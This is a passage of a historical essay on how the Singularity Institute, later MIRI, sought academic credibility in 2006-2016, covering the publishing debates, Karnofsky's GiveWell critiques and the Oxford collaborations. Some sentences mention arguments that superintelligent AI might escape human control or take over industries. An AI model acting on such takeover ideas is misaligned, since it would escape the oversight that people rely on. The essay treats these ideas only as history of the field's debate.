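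He may well have been right, but a million visitors is a weak measure, since it includes everyone who followed a link and left after ten seconds. Sotala had listed the institute's 27 visiting fellows, with their degrees from Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. A reader named SilasBarta replied that visitors are an input rather than an achievement, since they could all have spent their stay doing nothing. Popularity with the public is also different from academic credibility. The commenter who complained about availability bias conceded that other people can cite a paper "and be taken seriously", which they could not do with a Harry Potter story.

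One exchange under Sotala's post was about why a donor should care about academic acceptance. KPier, a reader who felt unable to judge the Singularity Institute's technical work, said they would become much more confident in the institute if timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when others can predict one's choice, became mainstream. XiXiDu, a persistent sceptic, answered that success in decision theory would be little evidence that the institute was right about AI. KPier thought the two were correlated, because people who do good work in one area are more likely to be right in a neighbouring one.

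Both had a point. Academic acceptance is mostly evidence of competence, and competent people can be badly wrong about the future. But it is still useful to donors who have nothing better to go on, as was the case for most donors in 2011.

### The case for writing papers

The Singularity Institute had begun writing for academics before Sotala made his count. The only item on his list with a citation was *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), a paper that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy. It disputes a belief Yudkowsky had held a decade earlier, that a more intelligent mind would also be kinder.

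Fox and Shulman consider three ways in which a very intelligent AI might come to treat people well. It might cooperate because doing so served its own purposes, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is enough, or likely to happen, unless the designers deliberately bring it about.

Bostrom reached a broader conclusion two years later in "The Superintelligent Will", published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will still tend to pursue similar intermediate ones. The Singularity Institute had therefore presented an important part of this argument to academics first, but in conference proceedings rather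 than a journal.

Muehlhauser wanted much more of this kind of writing. In a March 2011 LessWrong post, before he was an intern, he urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. According to his later summary of the post, he expected journal papers to impress some donors and make the institute look more credible. Short, well-referenced replies would also save the staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and other clever people might start to work on the problems once they could read about them in a familiar form.

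His advice was largely about language. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky explained "volition" with an example in which you want a diamond and must choose between two boxes. If you choose box A but the diamond is in box B, your volition in Yudkowsky's sense was to take box B.

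Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" cites no one. It gives the example of a person who chooses box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had terms for this, and would say that the person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means. Philosophers had also written a great deal about what people would want if fully informed, and had raised objections to theories of that sort. A philosopher who saw the paper use a new word for an old idea without mentioning these objections might reasonably stop reading.

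### The case against journals

Within weeks Muehlhauser had changed his mind. After talking to the staff in April, he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He wrote that Yudkowsky's web essays and Bostrom's online preprints seemed to have had more influence than their journal equivalents. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise, and reviewers disliked new ideas. He argued that it was easier to work with established academics who had already overcome these obstacles, as Shulman was doing.

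In his video that December, Muehlhauser said that much of the work on a paper comes after a journal has accepted it, when the author has already worked out the important ideas but spends dozens of hours adjusting sentences. He said the paper then appears between four months and two years late. Academics who need tenure have to put up with this, but the Singularity Institute did not, and it believed it was short of time.

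Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project, which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers began in January 2009. Gowers posted a hard unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers became confident that they had solved a harder problem that included the original one. Muehlhauser said that the Singularity Institute had done something similar, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky blogged about open problems in decision theory and readers responded with solutions.

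The analogy is weaker than it looks. Gowers and Terence Tao, who joined within hours, both had Fields Medals, so neither had to persuade mathematicians to take the blog seriously. Also, nobody in 2011 could check a forecast about superintelligence line by line, as mathematicians can check a proof.

Readers had already argued about a similar case under Muehlhauser's April post. One cited Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in topology, and put the proof online. Others answered that refereed versions had followed, and that one exceptional mathematician was a poor guide to the average unpublished paper. Somebody asked whether anyone would have noticed the proof if Perelman had been unknown. Another reader thought so, and gave the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician who had to write to only three mathematicians before one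 took him up. However, little is recorded about people who wrote to many more and gave up.

The best defence of journals in that discussion was that peer review improves papers. A reader with experience of the process wrote that a decent paper usually comes back with a detailed list of criticisms and is much better by the time it appears. Reviewers also stop authors from misrepresenting their opponents or citing only the literature that suits them. Specialists can spot these faults without help, but most readers of a paper, such as an academic new to Friendly AI, are not specialists in its exact subject.

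Muehlhauser's video also drew criticism from a reader called bryjnar, who asked where the progress was if the institute was really solving the most important problems in mathematics and philosophy, and suggested that Yudkowsky submit his draft on timeless decision theory to a journal. Bryjnar wrote that people would think the institute lacked rigour as long as it published so little, and that outsiders might worry they were right. Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more." He said he talked almost non-stop at work about the need to publish, and was squeezing in hours to write papers himself. He had started with summaries because nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly in one place.

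XiXiDu suspected that the institute would regard most real progress as too dangerous to release. bryjnar pointed out that this would be a serious problem, because the institute needed to show results to attract money and researchers. Muehlhauser thought that much of the research could be done openly. He later gave "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" as an example of a statement about secret work that would not convince most people that the institute could do research.

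In June 2012 Muehlhauser again defended academic papers, in a LessWrong exchange titled *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*. He agreed with his critic that the real discussion took place elsewhere. He said that a three-hour conversation the day before with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano had covered more than a 20-page paper could. But he still wanted papers because famous scientists receive far more strange theories than they can read, and many use peer review as a filter. Writing a paper also forced him to be clear. He complained that people who read Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson found five ways to interpret every other paragraph and no references to check.

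The critic reasonably replied that academic prestige comes mostly from posts at elite universities, which few people at the institute had, so the academics who dismissed its unreviewed work would probably have found another reason to dismiss it. Muehlhauser answered that he wanted certain people to think the institute credible enough to engage with, rather than prestige in general. Many of them, he said, would not check an author's university but would notice whether a paper dealt with earlier work.

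He had some evidence that papers could win people over. He had been informally asking prominent people in the field what had influenced them, and a good number named Yudkowsky's two 2008 chapters or Bostrom's 2003 article in *Utilitas*, "Astronomical Waste". The two he named, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, had both become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's article. He had not published the results, but they suggest that a few good papers could reach people whom a million words of essays had not.

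Less formal work could also reach academics, at least occasionally. Under the April post, a reader described a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation on how to act when uncertain about values. Its introduction listed three inspirations: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, with the longest discussion given to Yudkowsky. The reader still favoured publishing in mainstream venues.

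### What the Singularity Institute published

The largest product of the new effort was a group of chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly collection from Springer. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the closest thing the institute had to a standard academic statement of its case. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid growth in ability that might follow once AI systems can improve AI systems.

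Muehlhauser and Salamon begin their chapter by noting that people are bad at predicting technology over long periods, so they look for outcomes that many different paths could lead to. Eyes have evolved more than once, and markets have emerged in many societies, so one could expect either without knowing the route. They treat AI in the same way. A machine mind could have more hardware than a brain, and its owners could copy and modify it, so AI could go well beyond the human level however engineers first reach it. They conclude that such machines may not be very far off and that the change could then come quickly.

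This was a better way to argue with sceptics than defending one detailed story about the future, though it leaves open when any of this will happen. The collection also included critical responses to several chapters, and Hanson wrote the one on Muehlhauser and Salamon. The institute was therefore getting criticism in an academic book, though from a familiar critic, since Hanson was an FHI research associate who had debated Yudkowsky for years.

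In the same volume, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which returned to the problem of giving a machine human values and supplied the references that Yudkowsky had left out in 2004. Muehlhauser thought it looked "much less crankish" than *Creating Friendly AI*, although he and Helm had no elite university posts either. Reviewers' comments on both chapters varied in quality. He used the helpful ones, ignored the rest and thought the chapters were significantly better as a result. Yudkowsky found this kind of writing very difficult, so Muehlhauser and a team of remote assistants did much of the literature searching.

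Muehlhauser did not include original research among his reasons for writing papers. When his critic raised it, he said he hadn't even thought to list it, though it sometimes happened. A LessWrong reader joked that the institute was posting the Sequences to journal websites. The joke was unkind but close to the truth, and it described what the institute needed at the time, because its ideas were already online in a form that most academics would not read.

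The Singularity Institute's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that its research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed work forthcoming that year than they had published in all previous years combined. The LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012) lists five peer-reviewed works from 2000 to 2011. Yudkowsky wrote four, and Daniel Dewey, a research associate, wrote the fifth. All five appeared in edited books or conference proceedings, so the institute published no articles in peer-reviewed journals in its first twelve years.

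The same post listed eight works for 2012. According to a later update, four appeared on time, including a paper on safety engineering by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. The other four, including all three *Singularity Hypotheses* chapters on the list, were delayed until 2013, which supported Muehlhauser's complaint about delays. The institute also published four other conference papers, so it still finished 2012 with eight peer-reviewed publications, compared with five in the previous twelve years.

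Four of the eight publications came from associates rather than research fellows. Sotala himself, whom the institute had hired as a research fellow only in late 2012, wrote or co-wrote three of the other four. Shulman wrote the last one with Bostrom, a paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the evidence from evolution about how hard it is to build AI.

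## GiveWell's assessment and the weight of endorsements

Holden Karnofsky was the kind of reader Muehlhauser hoped to reach with papers. He was willing to listen, had little time, and did not know enough about AI to judge the Singularity Institute's technical claims. His charity evaluator, GiveWell, usually recommended charities with measured results in areas such as international aid. Its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, but the institute was trying to prevent something that had never happened, so it had no such results. Karnofsky instead looked at who supported the institute and what its people had achieved.

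He first gave his opinion in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post. He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he considered the institute a poor choice for donors. In the comments he complained that the usual case for charities working on existential risk would sound equally good regardless of the facts or the staff.

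### The interview and Jaan Tallinn

In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked the institute's staff whether he should tell their existing donors that it was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold" or a "sell". He already accepted that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk, but he doubted that the institute's work would help. Because he knew so little about AI, he gave his own doubts little weight and relied on how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with it for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

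The institute's staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as endorsers, and added that Google's general AI team had hired a friend of the community. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel. He had not heard of Tallinn, and said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. Neither endorser was an AI researcher, so their support showed only that the institute could persuade successful people in technology.

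Karnofsky also wanted to see patents, publications or products that people would pay for. The institute had some publications, but he discounted them because they were in philosophy, which he considered of "questionable relevance". By that standard, much of FHI's record would not have impressed him either. Academic credibility in one subject does not automatically carry over to another, so a philosopher's standing may not persuade someone who wants to hear from computer scientists.

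He suggested that the institute build something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. If its staff had unusual insight into general intelligence, some of it ought to be useful there, and a product would test them against something other than their own intuitions. The staff objected that publishing general knowledge about how to build AI could help someone else build an unfriendly one first. This was a good reason for a group with dangerous insights to keep quiet, but a group with no insights could have given the same reason, and an outsider had no way to tell them apart. The staff did not dispute that they had to prove themselves, and said they were trying to publish in journals and gain more prestigious affiliations.

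Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone that May, and they later published the conversation with six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky admitted that he was struggling to find a way to evaluate the team. Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he said that his knowledge of their research was limited, and that their most important contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI at all. He also reported that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

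Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be most likely to set it off.

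By the end of the emails, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found a specific disagreement. Karnofsky expected that the first general AI would probably be a program that gave advice and left people to act on it. Tallinn saw less than a 10% chance that such a program would come first, have no harmful side effects and never be used to make a more dangerous one. Karnofsky thought they differed more over philosophy and guesses about how people would use AI than over computer science.

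That conclusion fits poorly with his search for endorsements. He had told Tallinn that he could change his mind if the arguments themselves persuaded him, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. If the disagreement was mostly not about computer science, it is hard to say who those people were. A distinguished computer scientist would have no special authority on how to act under deep uncertainty, or on whether a company would let a powerful program act without supervision.

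### The 2012 criticisms and the replies

Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, posted on LessWrong in May. He had three main objections to its views on AI. He thought that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, since nobody could test the theory behind it beforehand, and that future technology would probably make the theory irrelevant. He also thought the institute had neglected *tool AI*, which would work out the best action and show it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, rather than carry it out.

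The other half of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky felt he had to judge the institute's general competence because it was not repeating an approach that had already worked. Muehlhauser, who saw a draft, said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky put this comment at the top of his post and counted it in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser answered him at length that July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

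Karnofsky's first complaint was that the institute argued badly. He had read most of what it had published and found no clear response to any of his three objections, which was a poor sign in a group whose goals included raising awareness of the danger. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He said that clear writing took time and money, and that the institute could not answer every objection in advance. He quoted Yudkowsky's point that experts had each found a different solution obvious, and that tool AI had not been the obvious one to pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky.

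The lack of impressive endorsements bothered Karnofsky as much as it had in 2011. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views. Their talks at the Singularity Summit made him suspect that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Perhaps they gave money because they liked the Summit. A clear statement from either would have shifted Karnofsky's view only "somewhat".

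Muehlhauser conceded that the complaint was generally true, despite three "celebrity endorsements" on the institute's new donations page. As far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, and that those pages discussed Yudkowsky's work but not the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics.

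Karnofsky next criticised the institute for avoiding *feedback loops*, ways of checking and correcting its work. He welcomed its recent strategic plan and monthly updates, but found their goals either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He thought the institute should aim for achievements that outsiders could recognise. Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract it from its mission, and that quick feedback was hard to get when a forecast might take thirty years to come true.

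He then weakened his own defence by writing that FHI also worked on the philosophy of long-term forecasting, yet had more "objectively impressive" accomplishments, including many peer-reviewed publications and major awards for Bostrom. The subject alone therefore could not explain why the Singularity Institute had so few. He added that by "objectively impressive" he meant "externally proclaimed", but reviewers and prize committees could not check a thirty-year forecast either.

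Karnofsky's sharpest criticism concerned rationality. The institute's staff and supporters often seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, and he had seen no good evidence for it. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, but he compared them to pleasant essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which would not show that the author could play. Better evidence would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, wealth or power. He worried that unjustified confidence led the institute to blame other people's poor reasoning when its arguments failed to persuade them, and to hire people who already agreed with it.

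Muehlhauser said that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, and that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route. He still thought that people at the institute were generally more rational than most, but admitted that he and they had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and replied that rationality was a strong predictor of success among people who already had an education and enough to live on.

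Karnofsky also saw little connection between the institute's goal and its daily work. The institute published little for the size of its staff, and its best-known researcher was writing popular books. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had to build a community before it could find the money and the exceptional mathematicians for a proper Friendly AI team. Karnofsky answered that a vaguer mission called for a more impressive organisation. Donors can judge a group with one narrow task by whether it completes the task, but they have to rely much more on a group's general ability when it aims to reduce AI risk in whatever way seems best.

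Karnofsky's last complaint was that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. He called this a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both, and had seen no satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had taken the money. Earlier in 2012, the institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay all of it, but it had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had since merged its accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member.

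The theft is relevant to whether a donor should trust the institute with money, though not to whether AI is dangerous. FHI's donations went through Oxford, so a thief there would presumably have had to get past the university's finance staff as well. Academic critics of the Singularity Institute rarely mentioned this practical benefit of belonging to a university.

Muehlhauser was harsher about the institute in the comments under Karnofsky's post than in his official reply. He wrote that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. The institute had also gone eleven years without basic practices such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, all of which were "literally from the *Nonprofits for Dummies* book". When another commenter suggested that these improvements needed more money,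 Muehlhauser said the obstacle to many of them had been "a gap in general rationality".

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. He thought this would do more for the institute's mission than giving to the institute. Muehlhauser argued that the institute would be easier to reform than to replace because it already had supporters, donors and experience, though he admitted that it also had "some bad reputation". Both rejected the argument, which many supporters wrongly accepted, that even a tiny chance of success was reason enough to support the institute because success would be worth so much.

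### What counted as an endorsement

Muehlhauser's best evidence of outside recognition was the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It was in use at 1,200 universities, according to the 2011 LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. The third edition (2009) mentioned Friendly AI in its first chapter and returned to it near the end. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* describes the later passage, which begins with more familiar worries, such as lost jobs and too much leisure.

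The textbook showed that two leading researchers considered the idea worth explaining to students, not that they agreed with it. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, a later LessWrong post, points out that the 2009 edition surveyed what Yudkowsky and others had said, while in the next edition, in 2020, Russell and Norvig spoke in their own voice about the problem of giving AI the right goals. One LessWrong reader noticed that the 2009 summary of Yudkowsky's position included "checks and balances" between AI systems, which sounded nothing like Yudkowsky. He concluded that Russell and Norvig had either misread Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. They were summarising one of Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so even this recognition owed something to Oxford.

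A group of AI researchers had given a more direct, unfavourable opinion. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested explaining to the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists were generally comfortable.

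This was the closest thing at the time to the expert rebuttal that Karnofsky assumed must exist. But a LessWrong reader who looked for the panel's reasons could not find any published. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, gave some idea of them about five years later in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but not urgent action. The panel had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally beginning to work.

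If researchers discounted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, their scepticism was not fully independent evidence against the institute. A donor who marked the institute down both for lacking academic standing and for failing to convince academics would have counted some of the same evidence twice. The panel's scepticism still deserved some weight, because its members knew far more than Karnofsky about the state of AI in 2009 and were right that little in the field was urgent that year.

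When Karnofsky looked for an answer to his point about tool AI, he found that the Singularity Institute's newest chapter referred readers to a 2012 paper by FHI's Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on *oracle AI*, which would only answer questions. Karnofsky thought the paper simply assumed that such a machine would be an agent trapped in a box, with goals of its own, and so did not address his idea. His objection applied to the Oxford authors as much as to the Singularity Institute, and their academic credentials did not answer it.

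Karnofsky was right to judge the paper by its argument. He was less consistent about its authors' agreement with the institute. He treated the lack of support from qualified people as evidence that the institute was wrong, but he did not ask what it meant that FHI, an Oxford group with the affiliations and publications he had been asking for, held much the same view of the danger. Perhaps he thought philosophers were the wrong experts, as his remark in 2011 suggests. Or he may have seen the two institutes as one circle of friends, so that FHI's agreement added little. Either would have been a fair reason to discount FHI, but he did not give one.

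### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years later, Karnofsky publicly reconsidered all of this. He published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. In the full account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he writes that he had once regarded the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise as "the most important data point" about the institute.

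Karnofsky had reasoned that if a subject is important, there is probably a community of experts on it. The institute's staff did not appear to be those experts, and the people who might be were not endorsing the institute. He thought the simplest explanation was that the experts knew of strong counterarguments and had not bothered to explain them. His best guess was that these counterarguments involved the difference between tools and agents. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool AI intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why AI would have to be an agent.

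Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger. He was also questioning MIRI, as the institute was now called, directly about its work. In Open Philanthropy (2013), a transcript from that October, Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt question its strategy. Karnofsky asked questions that an outsider could not have answered by counting endorsements: whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, whether its technical problems were likely to be useful, and whether it was talking to the right community.

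The biggest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it attracted a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He did not find the published criticisms compelling, and saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. After a conference on AI safety in early 2015, he concluded that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

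Technical progress also affected his view. He had expected that people would be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, and that tools would be at least as easy to build as agents. But deep learning, which trains large networks on data, made the reasoning hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. MIRI had meanwhile become better run and had dealt with some of his complaints about its lack of focus.

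Karnofsky now explained the experts' silence by saying that there were no experts, at least in the sense he had meant. The danger involved both technical and social questions, and no established field was responsible for studying it. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

### Whether the signs misled him

The value of experts' silence as evidence depends on whether they have examined the argument. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that experts endorse nine in ten of the sound arguments they examine and one in ten of the unsound ones.

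| Chance that experts examined the argument | Chance of silence if it is unsound | Chance of silence if it is sound | How many times likelier silence is if it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 1.1 |

Experts' silence is strong evidence against the argument if they have certainly examined it, but almost worthless as evidence if they probably have not. Karnofsky had reasoned as though they almost certainly had, and by 2015 he believed they probably had not.

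Karnofsky might have found this out earlier. In the February 2011 interview, he had said that he might have seen few good rebuttals because the people best placed to work on these questions were more or less ignoring the institute. Asking AI researchers whether they had a rebuttal required no expertise, and Tallinn had already asked around San Francisco without getting one. In July 2012, the *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* listed a dozen or so AI researchers and writers who had not regarded tool AI as the obvious solution. This was evidence against Karnofsky's guess about what the silent experts were thinking, and it came two years before the reaction to *Superintelligence* convinced him.

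On the other hand, Karnofsky could not investigate every strange idea that people sent to GiveWell. Most claims that no qualified person will endorse turn out to be wrong, and an evaluator who ignored this would waste a great deal of money. In Open Philanthropy's account, Karnofsky asks how far he was at fault. He does not think he misunderstood the arguments or rejected them out of stubbornness, and says he needed new evidence to change his mind. He concedes that other people had learned more with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. This is a fair assessment, though he was judging his own case.

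The signs were also much better evidence about the institute than about its subject. Karnofsky suspected that the Singularity Institute was badly run, and Muehlhauser, who had reason to defend it, largely agreed. Competent organisations usually keep proper accounts, consult their advisers and finish work that outsiders can recognise, so the institute's failure to do these things suggested poor management. A missing donor database was no evidence about whether machines might one day escape human control. Karnofsky kept the two questions apart in 2010, but by 2012 he was counting the lack of endorsements against both the institute and its subject.

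Karnofsky still relied on other people's judgement in 2016. Russell's agreement and the warm reception of Bostrom's book were both endorsements, and they did much to change his mind. He wrote that he would now give less weight to a lack of endorsements from recognised experts, and more to arguments that were getting attention among *effective altruists*, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. That community overlapped heavily with the supporters of both institutes. Karnofsky was by then sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though he thought a relatively minor one.

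## Joint work and the division of labour

Karnofsky judged the Singularity Institute mostly on its own record, but by 2012 much of that record was joint work with Oxford researchers. People from the two institutes had worked together since 2006. In most of these projects, the Singularity Institute did much of the writing and FHI provided an institutional setting that other academics recognised.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

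In November 2006 Robin Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several others started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about why people believe false things and how they might stop. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice on another blog that month, describes Overcoming Bias as part of FHI. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an FHI research associate, opened the blog on 20 November. Bostrom posted the next day, according to the article list in LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*.

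Bostrom and FHI gave Overcoming Bias its university connection, but other people did most of the work. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, and its *About* page credits Hanson and Yudkowsky with most of the posts. FHI did not pay either of them. Readers still thought of it as an Oxford blog. In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended it to friends as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and named Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. Yudkowsky therefore reached readers under Oxford's name, although the university's rules would have prevented it from hiring him.

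The blog also carried the most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's views to appear in those years. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace everyone else. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses each of its tools to improve the others and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers and led a skilled team that tried to do so. The team produced remarkable things, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came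 close to taking over any industry. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool sounds implausible, a small team of AIs should be different.

Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's team had not. They were still debating the question in person in 2011. Contributors to the blog shared with FHI evidently did not have to agree, and one of the Singularity Institute's best critics was an FHI associate.

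Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved from Overcoming Bias to a new sister site, LessWrong. When Sotala compared the institutes in 2011, he was unsure what FHI had contributed to LessWrong. Shulman told him it was "primarily endorsement, a link," and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias. George Mason University, not Oxford, paid Hanson's salary. Yudkowsky supplied most of the ideas and labour. Still, a link from a popular blog helps a new site a great deal, and Sandberg has a fair case for calling Overcoming Bias the seed of LessWrong.

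### From a web page to a citation

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), one about AI and one about the mistakes people make when they judge large risks. The second is a good example of how an idea from the Singularity Institute could gain academic standing.

Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) began as a document on the Singularity Institute's website. He starts by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and faceless corporations need a world to pursue their goals in. If people do destroy it, he argues, they will probably do so by mistake, so anyone who hopes to prevent this should learn how people make mistakes. The draft, dated 31 August 2006, has the institute's name and a Palo Alto address on its first page. An academic could have followed the argument easily,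 but citing it would have meant relying on an unreviewed manuscript by a self-taught author at an obscure charity.

The same first page also lists the chapter as forthcoming in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, so the editors had evidently agreed to take it, at least in principle, two years before publication. Both of Yudkowsky's chapters then went through peer review for the volume, according to the Singularity Institute's list in *Three new papers on AI risk*. This was probably a friendlier route than a journal, since Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for years and wanted a book on this subject, but it still involved more checking than Yudkowsky's web essays had received.

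Oxford University Press then published the chapter. Yudkowsky's qualifications had not changed, but anyone who wanted to use his argument could now cite an Oxford book with two academic editors.

Once the two chapters were published, other people could pass the work on without knowing where it came from. Both were cited, and the AI chapter spread furthest because Russell and Norvig summarised it in their textbook, where a student could learn about Friendly AI without hearing of the Singularity Institute. Writers could also cite a published chapter instead of repeating its argument. In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser cited the AI chapter, among other works, to support his claim that the first 20 solutions people think of for Friendly AI all fail. But he was citing a colleague, so this is no evidence that outsiders accepted the claim.

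Yudkowsky's chapter gained a great deal of credibility between 2006 and 2011, but very little of that credibility came from anyone testing its main claim, that the end of the world, if it comes, will be an accident. Peer review could establish that he had described the psychology properly, but not that this claim was true.

Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics. His work had appeared in an Oxford book six years before his paper with Bostrom, so his ideas entered academia earlier than in Ough's account, which credits that paper.

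### The Oxford conferences

FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Demis Hassabis came from DeepMind, then a new company, and attendees received an early manuscript of the book that became *Superintelligence*. Moshe Looks of Google praised Yudkowsky there, in the remark that Karnofsky and Tallinn later published. The Singularity Institute badly needed endorsements from people who built AI, and this was one of the best it ever got.

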